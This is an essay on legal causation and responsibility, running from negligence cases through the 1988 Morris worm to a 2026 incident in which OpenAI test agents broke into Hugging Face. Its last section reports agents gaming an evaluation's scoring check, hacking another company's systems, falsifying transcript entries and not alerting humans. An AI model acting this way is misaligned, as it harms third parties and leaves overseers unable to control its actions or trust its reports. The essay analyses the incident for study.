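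Few people could put figures like these on a real risk, and Hand said only that algebra might help clarify the idea. The formula shows why the engineers lost in 1966. Preventing the spill would have saved them money, so B was less than zero and any real risk was enough to make them negligent. The formula also makes the gardener look careless. If his bonfire had one chance in 200 of causing a $1 million pile-up, P × L was $5,000, while B was only the price of the petrol to take the leaves to the tip.

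### Thin skulls and exploding lamps

A careless person who causes a foreseeable injury is also liable for any worse harm that results from the victim's existing vulnerability. Molten metal splashed an English factory worker on the lip, and the burn developed into cancer because of a condition he already had. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Interactive key cases*, his employer had to pay for the cancer as well as the burn, although only the burn was foreseeable. Lawyers call this the thin skull rule, after an imaginary victim whose skull breaks at a tap that would only bruise anyone else.

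Judges have reconciled this rule with the Privy Council's statement that nobody should have to pay for unforeseeable damage by saying that the kind of injury must be foreseeable but its extent need not be. The court in the lip case, decided a year after the first *Wagon Mound* judgment, asked only whether the employer could have foreseen a burn. If the gardener's smoke causes a crash and one of the drivers has unusually brittle bones, the gardener has to pay for the extra fractures too. The rule is also practical, because without it a defendant could dispute how fast every victim should have healed.

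The way an accident happens need not be foreseeable either. One evening in November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle took a lamp inside to explore. The younger boy stumbled over the lamp and knocked it into the hole, where it broke. Some of the paraffin turned to vapour and exploded, sending a flame about thirty feet high. The boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

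Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts dismissed the boy's claim. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, an Australian note on the case, counsel for the Post Office accepted that the workmen might have foreseen a minor burn, but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything they could have expected of a small lamp. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided for the boy. The workmen should have left somebody on guard because a child might burn himself with a lamp, and the boy was burned in that way. Lord Jenkins pointed out that, under the Post Office's argument, a boy could recover damages if he set his clothes alight with the lamp but not if it exploded in his face.

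### Other people's choices

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that foreseeability does not account for many of the limits on liability. They thought judges mostly rely on the same ideas about causes as everyone else. In one of their examples, a man drops a lighted cigarette in some bracken, and a breeze fans the flames until they burn down a forest. The man caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it and the man did not.

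For Hart and Honoré, a later act normally relieves the earlier person of responsibility if it is free, deliberate, informed and intended to bring about the harm. This is close to what Davidson noticed when Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford. The works manager in Sydney knew about the oil and chose to restart the welding, but he didn't want to burn down his own wharf, so he is more like the breeze than the stranger. The drivers who braked in the smoke were only trying to avoid a crash, so their braking doesn't relieve the gardener of responsibility either.

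The principle has exceptions, because someone may have a duty to guard against the very choice another person makes. In another case that Oxford University Press summarises, a prisoner killed himself in a cell because the police had not supervised him properly. His act was voluntary and he meant to die, but the police still had to pay because the purpose of supervising him was to prevent his suicide. Hart and Honoré accepted exceptions of this sort, so their principle applies only when nobody had a duty to prevent the later act. To decide whether anybody had such a duty, a court will usually have to ask what was foreseeable.

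### The risks that made the act careless

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, has tried to state all this as a single rule. Its third *Restatement of Torts*, one of its influential summaries of American law, says that a person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. It calls this limit the scope of liability. Courts in several states have adopted this rule, though others still speak of proximate cause, as Andrews did.

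The Restatement's best-known illustration is a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a small girl, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot somebody, not because the gun was heavy. The hunter therefore doesn't have to pay for the broken toe, although his carelessness caused it. If she had shot someone, he would have had to pay, even if the bullet had bounced off a church bell first.

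In 2009 the Supreme Court of Iowa applied the rule in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*. A couple took a trampoline apart and left the pieces in their yard. Some weeks later a storm blew the top on to the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and was hurt. The court held that a jury could find that such an accident was one of the risks that made it careless to leave the pieces unsecured near a road. The gardener's smoke also blew on to a road, and a jury would probably find that crashes were among the risks of a smoky fire beside a motorway.

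### Is foreseeability elastic?

Critics complain that a judge can make almost any harm foreseeable or unforeseeable by choosing how to describe it. Nine months after the Edinburgh boy won in the House of Lords, the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory workman had knocked an asbestos cement lid into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Centigrade. Factories had used such lids for more than twenty years. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went closer to see where the lid had gone. A minute or two later the heat broke down the lid and released water, which turned to steam and threw the liquid out of the bath, burning Mr Doughty, who had only come to deliver a message.

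His counsel relied on the Edinburgh case, arguing that everyone knew an object falling into the bath might splash someone and burn him, and that hot liquid from the bath had burned Mr Doughty. The court answered that a chemical eruption is entirely different in kind from a splash, and took away the £150 that the trial judge had awarded him. Yet the House of Lords had treated an explosion of paraffin vapour as just another way for a lamp to burn a child. Both accidents are foreseeable if we describe them as burns, but not if we describe them as explosions. Feinberg called this freedom of description the accordion effect, and in these cases an injured person's compensation depends on which description the court chooses.

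A defender can reply that the court should choose the description that explains why the defendant ought to have been more careful. The workmen ought to have guarded the lamps because a child might burn himself with one. The factory's workers ought to have kept the lid from falling in because it might splash somebody within about a foot of the bath. Lowering it in gently would have been enough to guard against splashing, but the bath would still have erupted. Lord Justice Diplock made a similar point when he said that, as far as anyone knew, they could have put the lid in on purpose without endangering anyone. The cases do differ in this way, and the scope of liability rule directs judges to look for that difference.

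It still leaves some room for judgment, because somebody has to decide how broad the reason was. Perhaps the workers ought to have kept the lid out because it was unwise to let anything fall into a bath of molten cyanide, which is roughly what the trial judge thought. But the rival test of directness, from *Polemis*, is no firmer. The Privy Council complained that judges who tried to apply it had replaced "direct" with "immediate physical" and then with "precipitating", without finding out where to draw the line. Foreseeability at least settles the easy cases, such as the broken toe, and gives the parties a question they can bring evidence on.

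What people can foresee also changes, which some critics count as a further kind of elasticity. In an 1872 case, a man washed a van in the street during a severe frost. The water froze further down the road, where a horse slipped on it and broke a leg. The court thought that he couldn't reasonably have expected this, but in 1966 the Privy Council suggested that a modern court might expect him to be more alert. That seems proper. After Mr Doughty's accident, a chemical company that used similar lids tested them and found that they always caused an eruption in liquid that hot. If a lid had been knocked into a factory's bath the following year, the owners could hardly have claimed that the eruption was unforeseeable.

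### Paying without fault

Mr Doughty had done nothing wrong, and Lord Justice Harman thought there might be a case for making employers insure their workers against such accidents, but he did not think that judges could do this through the law of negligence. Under strict liability, a person must pay for certain harms however careful he was. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused mine shafts and flooded his neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought on to his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

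Strict liability would also change who pays for the damage in the warehouse case. When the trays cost $1,000 and the only risk is a 1% chance of ruining $50,000 worth of carpets, the warehouse owner isn't negligent if she goes without them, so the carpet shop bears the loss. Under strict liability, she would have to pay the $50,000 if the carpets were ruined. She still wouldn't buy the trays, because the risk would cost her only $500 on average. Strict liability therefore wouldn't make anyone more careful here, but it would move the loss from the shop to the person who profits from storing the fluid. It might also lead her to reconsider storing the fluid there at all.

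Strict liability, which doesn't require fault, doesn't necessarily cover consequences that nobody could foresee. The first *Wagon Mound* judgment left *Rylands* untouched, but in 1993 the House of Lords held that the *Rylands* rule applies only to foreseeable kinds of damage. The case concerned solvent that had seeped from a tannery into a water company's borehole. The tannery did not have to pay, because when the solvent was spilling on its floor, nobody could have expected it to spoil drinking water more than a mile away.

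Honoré thought strict liability has a moral basis. In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), he argued that the outcomes of our acts belong to us whether or not we are at fault. When we act, we are in effect betting on how things will turn out. We take the credit if they turn out well, even when luck helped us, so it is only fair that we answer for them if they turn out badly. He argued that most people gain more than they lose from this over a lifetime. He also thought that without it we would have no history or character of our own, since a person who disowned every result of his acts could not say that he had built a house or raised a child. But in his view, owning an outcome may call only for an apology or an explanation, and a legal duty to pay compensation requires a further reason, such as fault or an unusually dangerous activity.

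This explains why the lorry driver should go to see the child's parents, but it is less convincing as an account of a fair bet. Nobody asked the driver whether he wanted to take part in the bet, and he earns the same wage for every safe journey. Honoré acknowledged that clumsy and slow-witted people will lose more often through no fault of their own. He limited the argument to people who have at least an ordinary ability to succeed at what they do, but some of them still have much better odds than others.

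Honoré's argument also needs a limit on which outcomes are ours, or the gardener would get credit for the driver's cure and Richard would have to answer for Hitler. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, proposed that an outcome is ours only if we could have foreseen and avoided it. That excludes Hitler, but it also excuses the lorry driver, who could not have avoided hitting the child. The courts' test of whether the outcome was of a foreseeable kind might be a better limit. It would include the lorry driver, since anyone who drives a lorry knows that lorries sometimes kill people, but not Richard, who had no reason to expect that sparing a pregnant woman would lead to a dictator.

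## A program that spread further than its author meant: the 1988 Morris worm

Unlike the lorry driver, who was doing nothing unlawful when the child ran out, Robert Tappan Morris was already breaking the law when his program went wrong. The American courts had to decide whether this made him guilty of a serious crime for damage he had tried to prevent.

In the autumn of 1988, Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 2 November he released it on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities, laboratories and military sites. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment in his appeal, he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came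 from Cornell.

Morris then went out to dinner. When he returned about three hours later, Cornell's computer was slow to respond. Copies of the worm were piling up on computers around the country, and many of the machines crashed. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. He also thought of sending a second worm to destroy the first. *Student Tells How 'Worm' Went Wild* (Associated Press, 1990) reports that he told the jury at his trial he decided against this after seeing how unpredictable the first one was.

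### What Morris was trying to do

Morris testified that he wanted to see if he could write a program that would "spread as widely as possible". The appeal judges said his goal was to show how poor the security of computer networks was. According to the Computer History Museum's *Robert T. Morris*, Morris apologised in 2008 and said he had been trying to estimate the size of the internet.

These accounts are compatible, since a program that spread widely could have served both of the other purposes. But the last dates from twenty years later, and Merton warned how hard it is to tell truth from rationalisation in such cases. The worm's design is better evidence, because Morris settled it before anything went wrong. He meant the worm to use little computing time and to escape notice. A crashed computer was no use to him and revealed the worm, so he would have had all he wanted if every machine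 had kept working normally.

A commission at Cornell reached a similar conclusion without interviewing Morris, who declined on his lawyer's advice. It relied on his computer files, telephone records, and interviews with people at Cornell and Harvard. According to Comer's *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989), the commission found that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely but probably did not mean it to destroy data. It found no evidence that he wanted the worm to replicate uncontrollably, but still accused him of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences.

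Other people claimed that the worm had done good by making the public more aware of computer security. The claim had some merit, because the Defense Department's research agency set up a computer emergency team within weeks. According to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989), the commission replied that the awareness was an accidental by-product, and that society doesn't condone burglary just because it makes people worry about their locks. If the judges were right about Morris's goal, greater awareness was closer to what he wanted than the commission suggested. But a program that nobody notices can show that security is poor only if its author plans to reveal it later.

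### One time in seven

Morris knew that several copies of the worm on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it. He therefore made the worm check each computer for an existing copy. It was supposed to copy itself only to computers that had none.

But he worried that other programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

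A computer that already has one copy of the worm gains one extra copy after 7 more contacts and ten after 70. The speed at which they arrive matters because computers were typically shut down once every week or two, which killed the worm on them. If a computer is shut down once a week and has 7 contacts in that time, it gains only one extra copy before the shutdown, and probably nobody notices. At 70 contacts an hour, it gains 240 extra copies in the first day.

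The extra copies also made contacts of their own. If every computer in a network already had the worm and each copy made 7 contacts an hour, each copy would add another copy every hour, so the total would double hourly. After ten hours there would be about a thousand copies for every one at the start, if the computers could run that many. These rates are invented, but the example shows why misjudging the number of contacts could do so much harm.

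Morris had foreseen what repeated copies would do and had taken two precautions: the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, and he relied on shutdowns to remove copies. He then weakened the first precaution to protect the worm, and underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. He intended the worm to copy itself on to computers that falsely reported having a copy. He also foresaw that it would occasionally add an extra copy to computers that already had one, as a side effect. He did not foresee the crashes, but they were foreseeable, since he had designed the program to avoid them. In a negligence case, he could not have argued that nobody would expect this kind of harm, because he had expected it himself, though he misjudged its extent.

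### How much damage the worm did

Newspapers reported that the worm had infected 6,000 computers. The GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, traced this figure to a guess. Somebody at MIT estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the machines there, and somebody then applied that percentage to all 60,000 computers on the internet. But other places did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the network thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

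Nobody officially counted the infected computers, partly because nobody was in charge of the internet. The Cornell commission could not confirm the figure of 6,000 and said only that the total was "surely in the thousands". The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) still repeats the figure as an estimate.

The estimates of cost are even less reliable. The Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. Two government laboratories alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, so his lower figure is too low if they counted correctly. A computer security industry association, whose members sell protection and so had an interest in a high figure, estimated the damage at about $96 million, which the commission called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving".

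GAO found that the worm had not altered or destroyed any files and had done no lasting damage. Most of the cost was the time staff spent getting computers working again, and each site could count that time in its own way. The uncertainty about the total did not help Morris in court, because the law he was accused of breaking required a loss of only $1,000.

### What the prosecution had to prove

In July 1989 a federal grand jury indicted Morris on one felony count, as Markoff reported in *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network* (1989). The charge came under a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 that applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use of the computer, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Such computers included the government's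 own machines and some others.

The jury convicted Morris, and he appealed. He argued mainly that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as to the access, so the prosecution had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers. If he was right, the conviction was in doubt. GAO had explained that an outcome is legally intentional if it was an objective of the conduct, and there was little sign that Morris aimed to crash computers. Even the weaker word "knowingly" would have required him to be aware that the result was practically certain.

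The government answered that a comma separates the phrase about access from the phrase about damage, so "intentionally" applied only to the access. The judges did not think the comma could settle the question, because courts had often applied a word like "intentionally" to later parts of a sentence regardless of punctuation, so they looked at the provision's legislative history.

The earlier version of the law, from 1984, covered anyone who knowingly accessed a computer without authorisation and then knowingly used, changed or destroyed information in it, or prevented its authorised use. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally", but put the new word only before "accesses". The judges took the absence of a second "intentionally" as a sign that Congress no longer required any particular state of mind about the damage.

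The reason Congress gave for changing the word supports the same conclusion. A Senate committee had worried that "knowingly" might apply to a person who stumbled into somebody else's files by accident, which is a concern about how people get into a computer and not about what happens afterwards.

Morris replied that the Senate committee had also described the new crime as one for people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and that a House committee had called it a "malicious damage" felony. Both descriptions fit his reading better than the government's. He also argued that other parts of the Act mentioned a state of mind twice because they used one standard for the access and another for the result. The judges found this plausible, but pointed out that the 1984 version had repeated the same standard, which his explanation did not cover.

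In 1991 the appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. It treated the congressional committees' remarks about intentional damage as isolated language. The court's reading is reasonable, but the case was closer than this suggests. A drafter may delete a repeated "intentionally" because he thinks the first one already covers both the access and the damage, and two committees seem to have understood the provision that way.

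Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, since he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges replied that permission to use some computers did not give him permission to use others.

Morris could have received a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The trial judge instead sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the costs of his supervision. Spafford (1994) noted in *Re: Internet Worm* that this sentence fell outside the federal sentencing guidelines, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

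### Intent under one description

Morris intentionally accessed other people's computers without authorisation, but he did not intentionally disable them. The statute required the prosecution to prove intent only under the first of these descriptions of his act. The prosecution could then charge him with the loss because the loss followed from the access.

This meant that nobody had to claim Morris was trying to cripple the internet. The jury could believe everything he said about his purpose and still convict him. It also made the law stricter than negligence law in one respect, because the judges did not say that an intruder had to be able to foresee even the kind of damage he caused.

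The rule can look unfair. Suppose two students enter the same government computer without permission, just to look around. The first leaves everything as it was, but the second sets off a fault that nobody knew about, and the repairs cost $2,000. The Act treated an intentional trespass into a government computer as a misdemeanour, and made it a felony if it caused a loss of $1,000 or more. Like Cushman's two drunk drivers, the students made the same choice with the same knowledge, but on the judges' reading only the second is a felon.

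A defender of the rule can reply that the second student chose the unlawful act that carried the risk. We want lorry drivers to go on driving, so it seems harsh to punish a careful one for an accident. But an intruder can avoid the risk by staying out of other people's computers, and nobody loses anything if he does. Honoré's idea that we bet on the outcomes of our acts is also more convincing here, because the student didn't have to take the risk.

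This is a good reason to make the student pay for the repairs, since otherwise the laboratory would have to, but it less clearly justifies a more serious conviction. A burglar who knocks over a vase in the dark should pay for it, but he is no more wicked than a burglar who misses it. A judge who wants to discourage burglary has the same reason to punish both.

Morris is a poor example for the critics, however. Unlike the second student, he knew that extra copies could crash a computer, deliberately let the worm make some, and released it on a network where, as he told the jury, he couldn't control it. He could have tried it first on a few disconnected computers that he had permission to use. The reply that he chose the risk is therefore much stronger for Morris than for an intruder who unknowingly triggers a hidden fault. One can still think that a felony was too much. Computerwoche's *Where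 is Robert Morris now* quotes Spafford, a computer scientist who had analysed the worm, as saying that the penalty was too harsh and that a misdemeanour charge might have been better.

### Three grades of damage

Congress met part of the objection in 1996, when it amended the Act to distinguish between damage a person causes intentionally, recklessly, or without intent or recklessness. Recklessness here means, roughly, knowing about a serious risk and taking it without a good enough reason. The table gives the usual maximum prison sentences for a first offence.

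| State of mind about the damage | What the person did | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended it | Knowingly transmitted a program, code or command | 10 years |
| Was reckless about it | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | 5 years |
| Neither | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | 1 year |

The two longer sentences apply only if the damage is serious enough, for example if it costs at least $5,000 in a year or affects ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year. Damage now includes making a system less available, which removes a doubt GAO raised in 1989 about whether merely slowing a computer would count.

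A student who sets off a hidden fault would now be guilty of a misdemeanour, however much the repairs cost. The law still holds him responsible for damage he neither intended nor foresaw, but no longer treats him like someone who knowingly took the risk.

Morris is harder to place. His lawyers would point to the check he built into the worm and say that he honestly thought he had solved the problem, but that he got a number wrong. Prosecutors would say that he knew what a wrong number would do and released the worm anyway. He could go to prison for five years if the jury agreed with the prosecutors, but for no more than one if it agreed with his lawyers.

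## What the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing, and who answers for it

Morris wrote every instruction in his worm, so people could infer from its design what he was trying to do. A modern AI agent, which is a program built on a language model, instead chooses each action itself until it finishes a task or runs out of time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

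According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both could be right, because people can foresee actions they didn't direct, as a farmer can foresee that his bull might charge at walkers.

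### What the investigators found

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what the agents were trying to do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine of its researchers, and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records an agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it wrote out as it worked.

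OpenAI had given the agents tasks from a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

The instructions required agents to solve each task in one particular way and warned that any other approach would fail, but the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat were stuck on these impossible tasks. They soon had correct answers, but they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for how they had obtained the answers. They hoped to learn more about the scoring from data at Hugging Face.

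The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to get past this check. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they understand that OpenAI never put it into use. The agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

### The reasons the agents gave

The investigators used an AI model to label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. The labels showed that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts. They also showed that 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up, 25 were carrying out an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help the other agents.

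When limited to one main reason for each agent, the model labeled about 60% as trying to understand the scoring program and about 30% as looking for solutions or records. The two reasons are hard to tell apart, because an agent might look for records to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but joined because they hoped to find something worth sharing. Some even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain this.

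The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of this. Agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and the researchers found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. A third carried on but avoided interfering with machines that Hugging Face was running.

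A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to. One agent wondered whether to report what it had found, then decided that reporting wasn't its task. The worker at Anscombe's pump gave much the same reason when he said he was only doing his job.

### How far written reasoning shows motive

Anscombe learned what the man at the pump was doing by asking him why. An agent's transcript has one advantage over his answer, because the agent wrote its reasons while it was working, not after being accused. The agents also seem to have written down their thoughts fairly openly, even though many wanted to hide their actions from the scoring program.

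Even so, a language model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, added hints to questions and found that when their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so only about a quarter of the time. Both experiments used older models than the ones in the attack, but they show why we can't assume that a transcript contains all of an agent's reasons.

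The agents had been working for days on ways to deceive the scoring program before they turned to Hugging Face, so their stated motive, that they went there for the same purpose, is believable. The transcripts are much weaker evidence that an agent had no other motive.

There is also a problem with how the transcripts were read. Most were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They checked what they could by hand, but admitted that they often had to rely on the model's account.

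The records were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler falsifications.

OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In another footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

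The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't do the most useful check, which was to give fresh copies the same tasks, tell them exactly how the scoring worked, and see whether they still went after Hugging Face. Ward and colleagues proposed this behavioural test of intention. The attack itself provides only a rough substitute. By the morning of 12 July, the agents had found little that helped them fool the scoring program, and their activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. But many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by then, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from agents abandoning the attack and how much from runs ending.

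### Cheating, attack or accident

If we accept the reasons the agents gave, we can put them in an order like Anscombe's. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked, and they wanted to learn that so they could pass the test. They were therefore both cheating on a test and attacking a company. The attack was their means of cheating, so if an AI agent can intend anything, these agents intended the attack. Saying that they were only trying to pass a test is no defence, just as Anscombe's niece could not defend herself by saying that she was only trying to get her legacy.

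The transcripts don't support the claim that the agents meant to harm Hugging Face. Harming the company did nothing to help them pass. The harm was at most a side effect they foresaw, and the agent that left the running machines alone seems to have been trying to avoid it.

"An accident during an evaluation" describes what happened from OpenAI's side. The company was measuring what its models could do, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted them to break into Hugging Face. But "accident" can suggest a freak event, such as a single machine going wrong. Of the 533 agents in contact with one another while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined it. Most of these agents would probably do the same again in the same situation.

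The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which stretches the description of what OpenAI did to include what its agents did. This accordion effect is harder to accept here than in the case of the officer who pressed a button and sank the *Bismarck*, because the agents, unlike anything the officer set off, made thousands of choices after OpenAI started the test. The more those choices resemble a person's, the odder it is to say that OpenAI attacked anyone. But OpenAI also had more reason to monitor agents that could make such choices.

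Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released to the public, so the real complaint is that OpenAI failed to contain them. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, which makes the attack sound like the fault of a product already on sale.

### What OpenAI foresaw, and what it should have foreseen

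The agents knew that they were entering another company's systems without permission, but OpenAI apparently didn't know. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The agents intended the break-in as a means to an end. OpenAI didn't foresee that running a test would lead to it, though it may still have been foreseeable.

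Bonta called the attack foreseeable after it had happened, when hindsight makes most things look likely. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying in August that the attack had felt "very weird and unprecedented". To show that OpenAI was negligent, a critic needs evidence from before the attack.

OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, which suggests that it knew they might do harm if they got out, just as Morris's precaution showed that he knew what extra copies of his worm could do. For the test, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks. Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. On 26 June, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's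 internal systems. The investigators did not examine how much OpenAI knew about these events at the time.

California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Noticing the signs and carrying on would be reckless, whereas if OpenAI missed them, it may have been careless. Bonta's office will need internal messages or logs to show which happened.

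The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. To bear on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, some of the cases must have happened before it, and OpenAI must have known about them by then.

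OpenAI could be responsible for the attack without having foreseen how it would come about, as with the Edinburgh boy and the lamp. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate to break into a company because they feared a check that wasn't in use. But the obvious danger in testing the hacking abilities of AI agents is that they will get out and hack somebody, and they did. If OpenAI was careless in containing them, the attack was the kind of harm it should have guarded against.

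OpenAI hasn't conceded any of this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That is a poor defence against negligence, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. If every lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could have foreseen it too. Showing that other labs were no more careful wouldn't be enough either, because a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution. Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable on that reasoning in 1932 for going to sea without working radios, although hardly any tugs carried them.

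Another careless developer would now find it harder to claim surprise. On 4 December a federal judge in Texas refused to let a company use AI tools to examine its opponents' source code in a patent dispute. Law360's *No AI Review Of Code In Cisco, Fortinet IP Case, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he accepted there was a "cognizable risk" of the tools breaking out of their restricted environment. His order is evidence of what people expected in December, after months of headlines about such escapes, but not of what OpenAI should have expected in July.

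### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause harms that nobody is responsible for. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control how it behaves. But a machine that learns keeps changing its behaviour, and eventually neither can predict it. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not control, and we can't blame the machine either. He called this the responsibility gap. He thought we must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that our usual ways of assigning responsibility will fail.

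The most direct reply to Matthias is that a person can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular harm. A man who keeps a vicious dog doesn't know whom it will bite or when, but he knows enough to mend the fence. Matthias could answer that we understand dogs much better than learning machines. But not understanding a powerful machine is a reason to be careful with it, and whoever switches it on controls that decision.

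In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson replied that a responsibility gap would come from human choices, not from the technology. People decide whether to use machines they can't control and who will answer for them. A law that makes the operator pay does settle who pays, but it doesn't answer Matthias's question, which was whether making the operator pay would be just.

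John Danaher accepted in 2016 that the law could find someone to compensate people harmed by robots, but thought a "retribution gap" would remain. People who are wronged often want to see someone punished who deserves it. If a robot does the harm and its makers were only careless, nobody may deserve the punishment people want. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argued that there are several responsibility gaps with different causes. One is in public accountability, which suffers when officials and companies can't explain to citizens what a system did and why.

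Matthias's argument doesn't excuse OpenAI. The company couldn't predict each agent's behaviour, but it chose the test, how many agents to run, how long to run them and how closely to watch them. If it was careless about any of these, we can blame it for that even though it didn't control every action.

Danaher's gap describes what happened better. The break-in looks deliberate, and if 700 people had done it, prosecutors would have looked for 700 defendants. Yet the only people to blame seem to have been careless at worst. Punishing them as if they had planned the attack would satisfy the wish for retribution, but they wouldn't deserve that punishment.

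### Nobody meant to break in

A criminal prosecutor would have trouble even under the law under which Morris was convicted, because it requires intentional access. The agents accessed Hugging Face's systems, apparently on purpose, but a prosecutor can't charge a program, and OpenAI's staff meant to run a test. A company can commit a crime through its employees, but generally only if an employee had the required state of mind. The case would be different if someone at OpenAI had noticed the attack and let it continue.

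Lack of the required intent is therefore a strong defence to a charge of hacking. Some people will conclude that the law needs a new crime, since any company could otherwise have its agents do things it would be taken to court for if its employees did them. A crime of recklessly testing dangerous agents would cover the worst cases without requiring a jury to decide what an agent intended.

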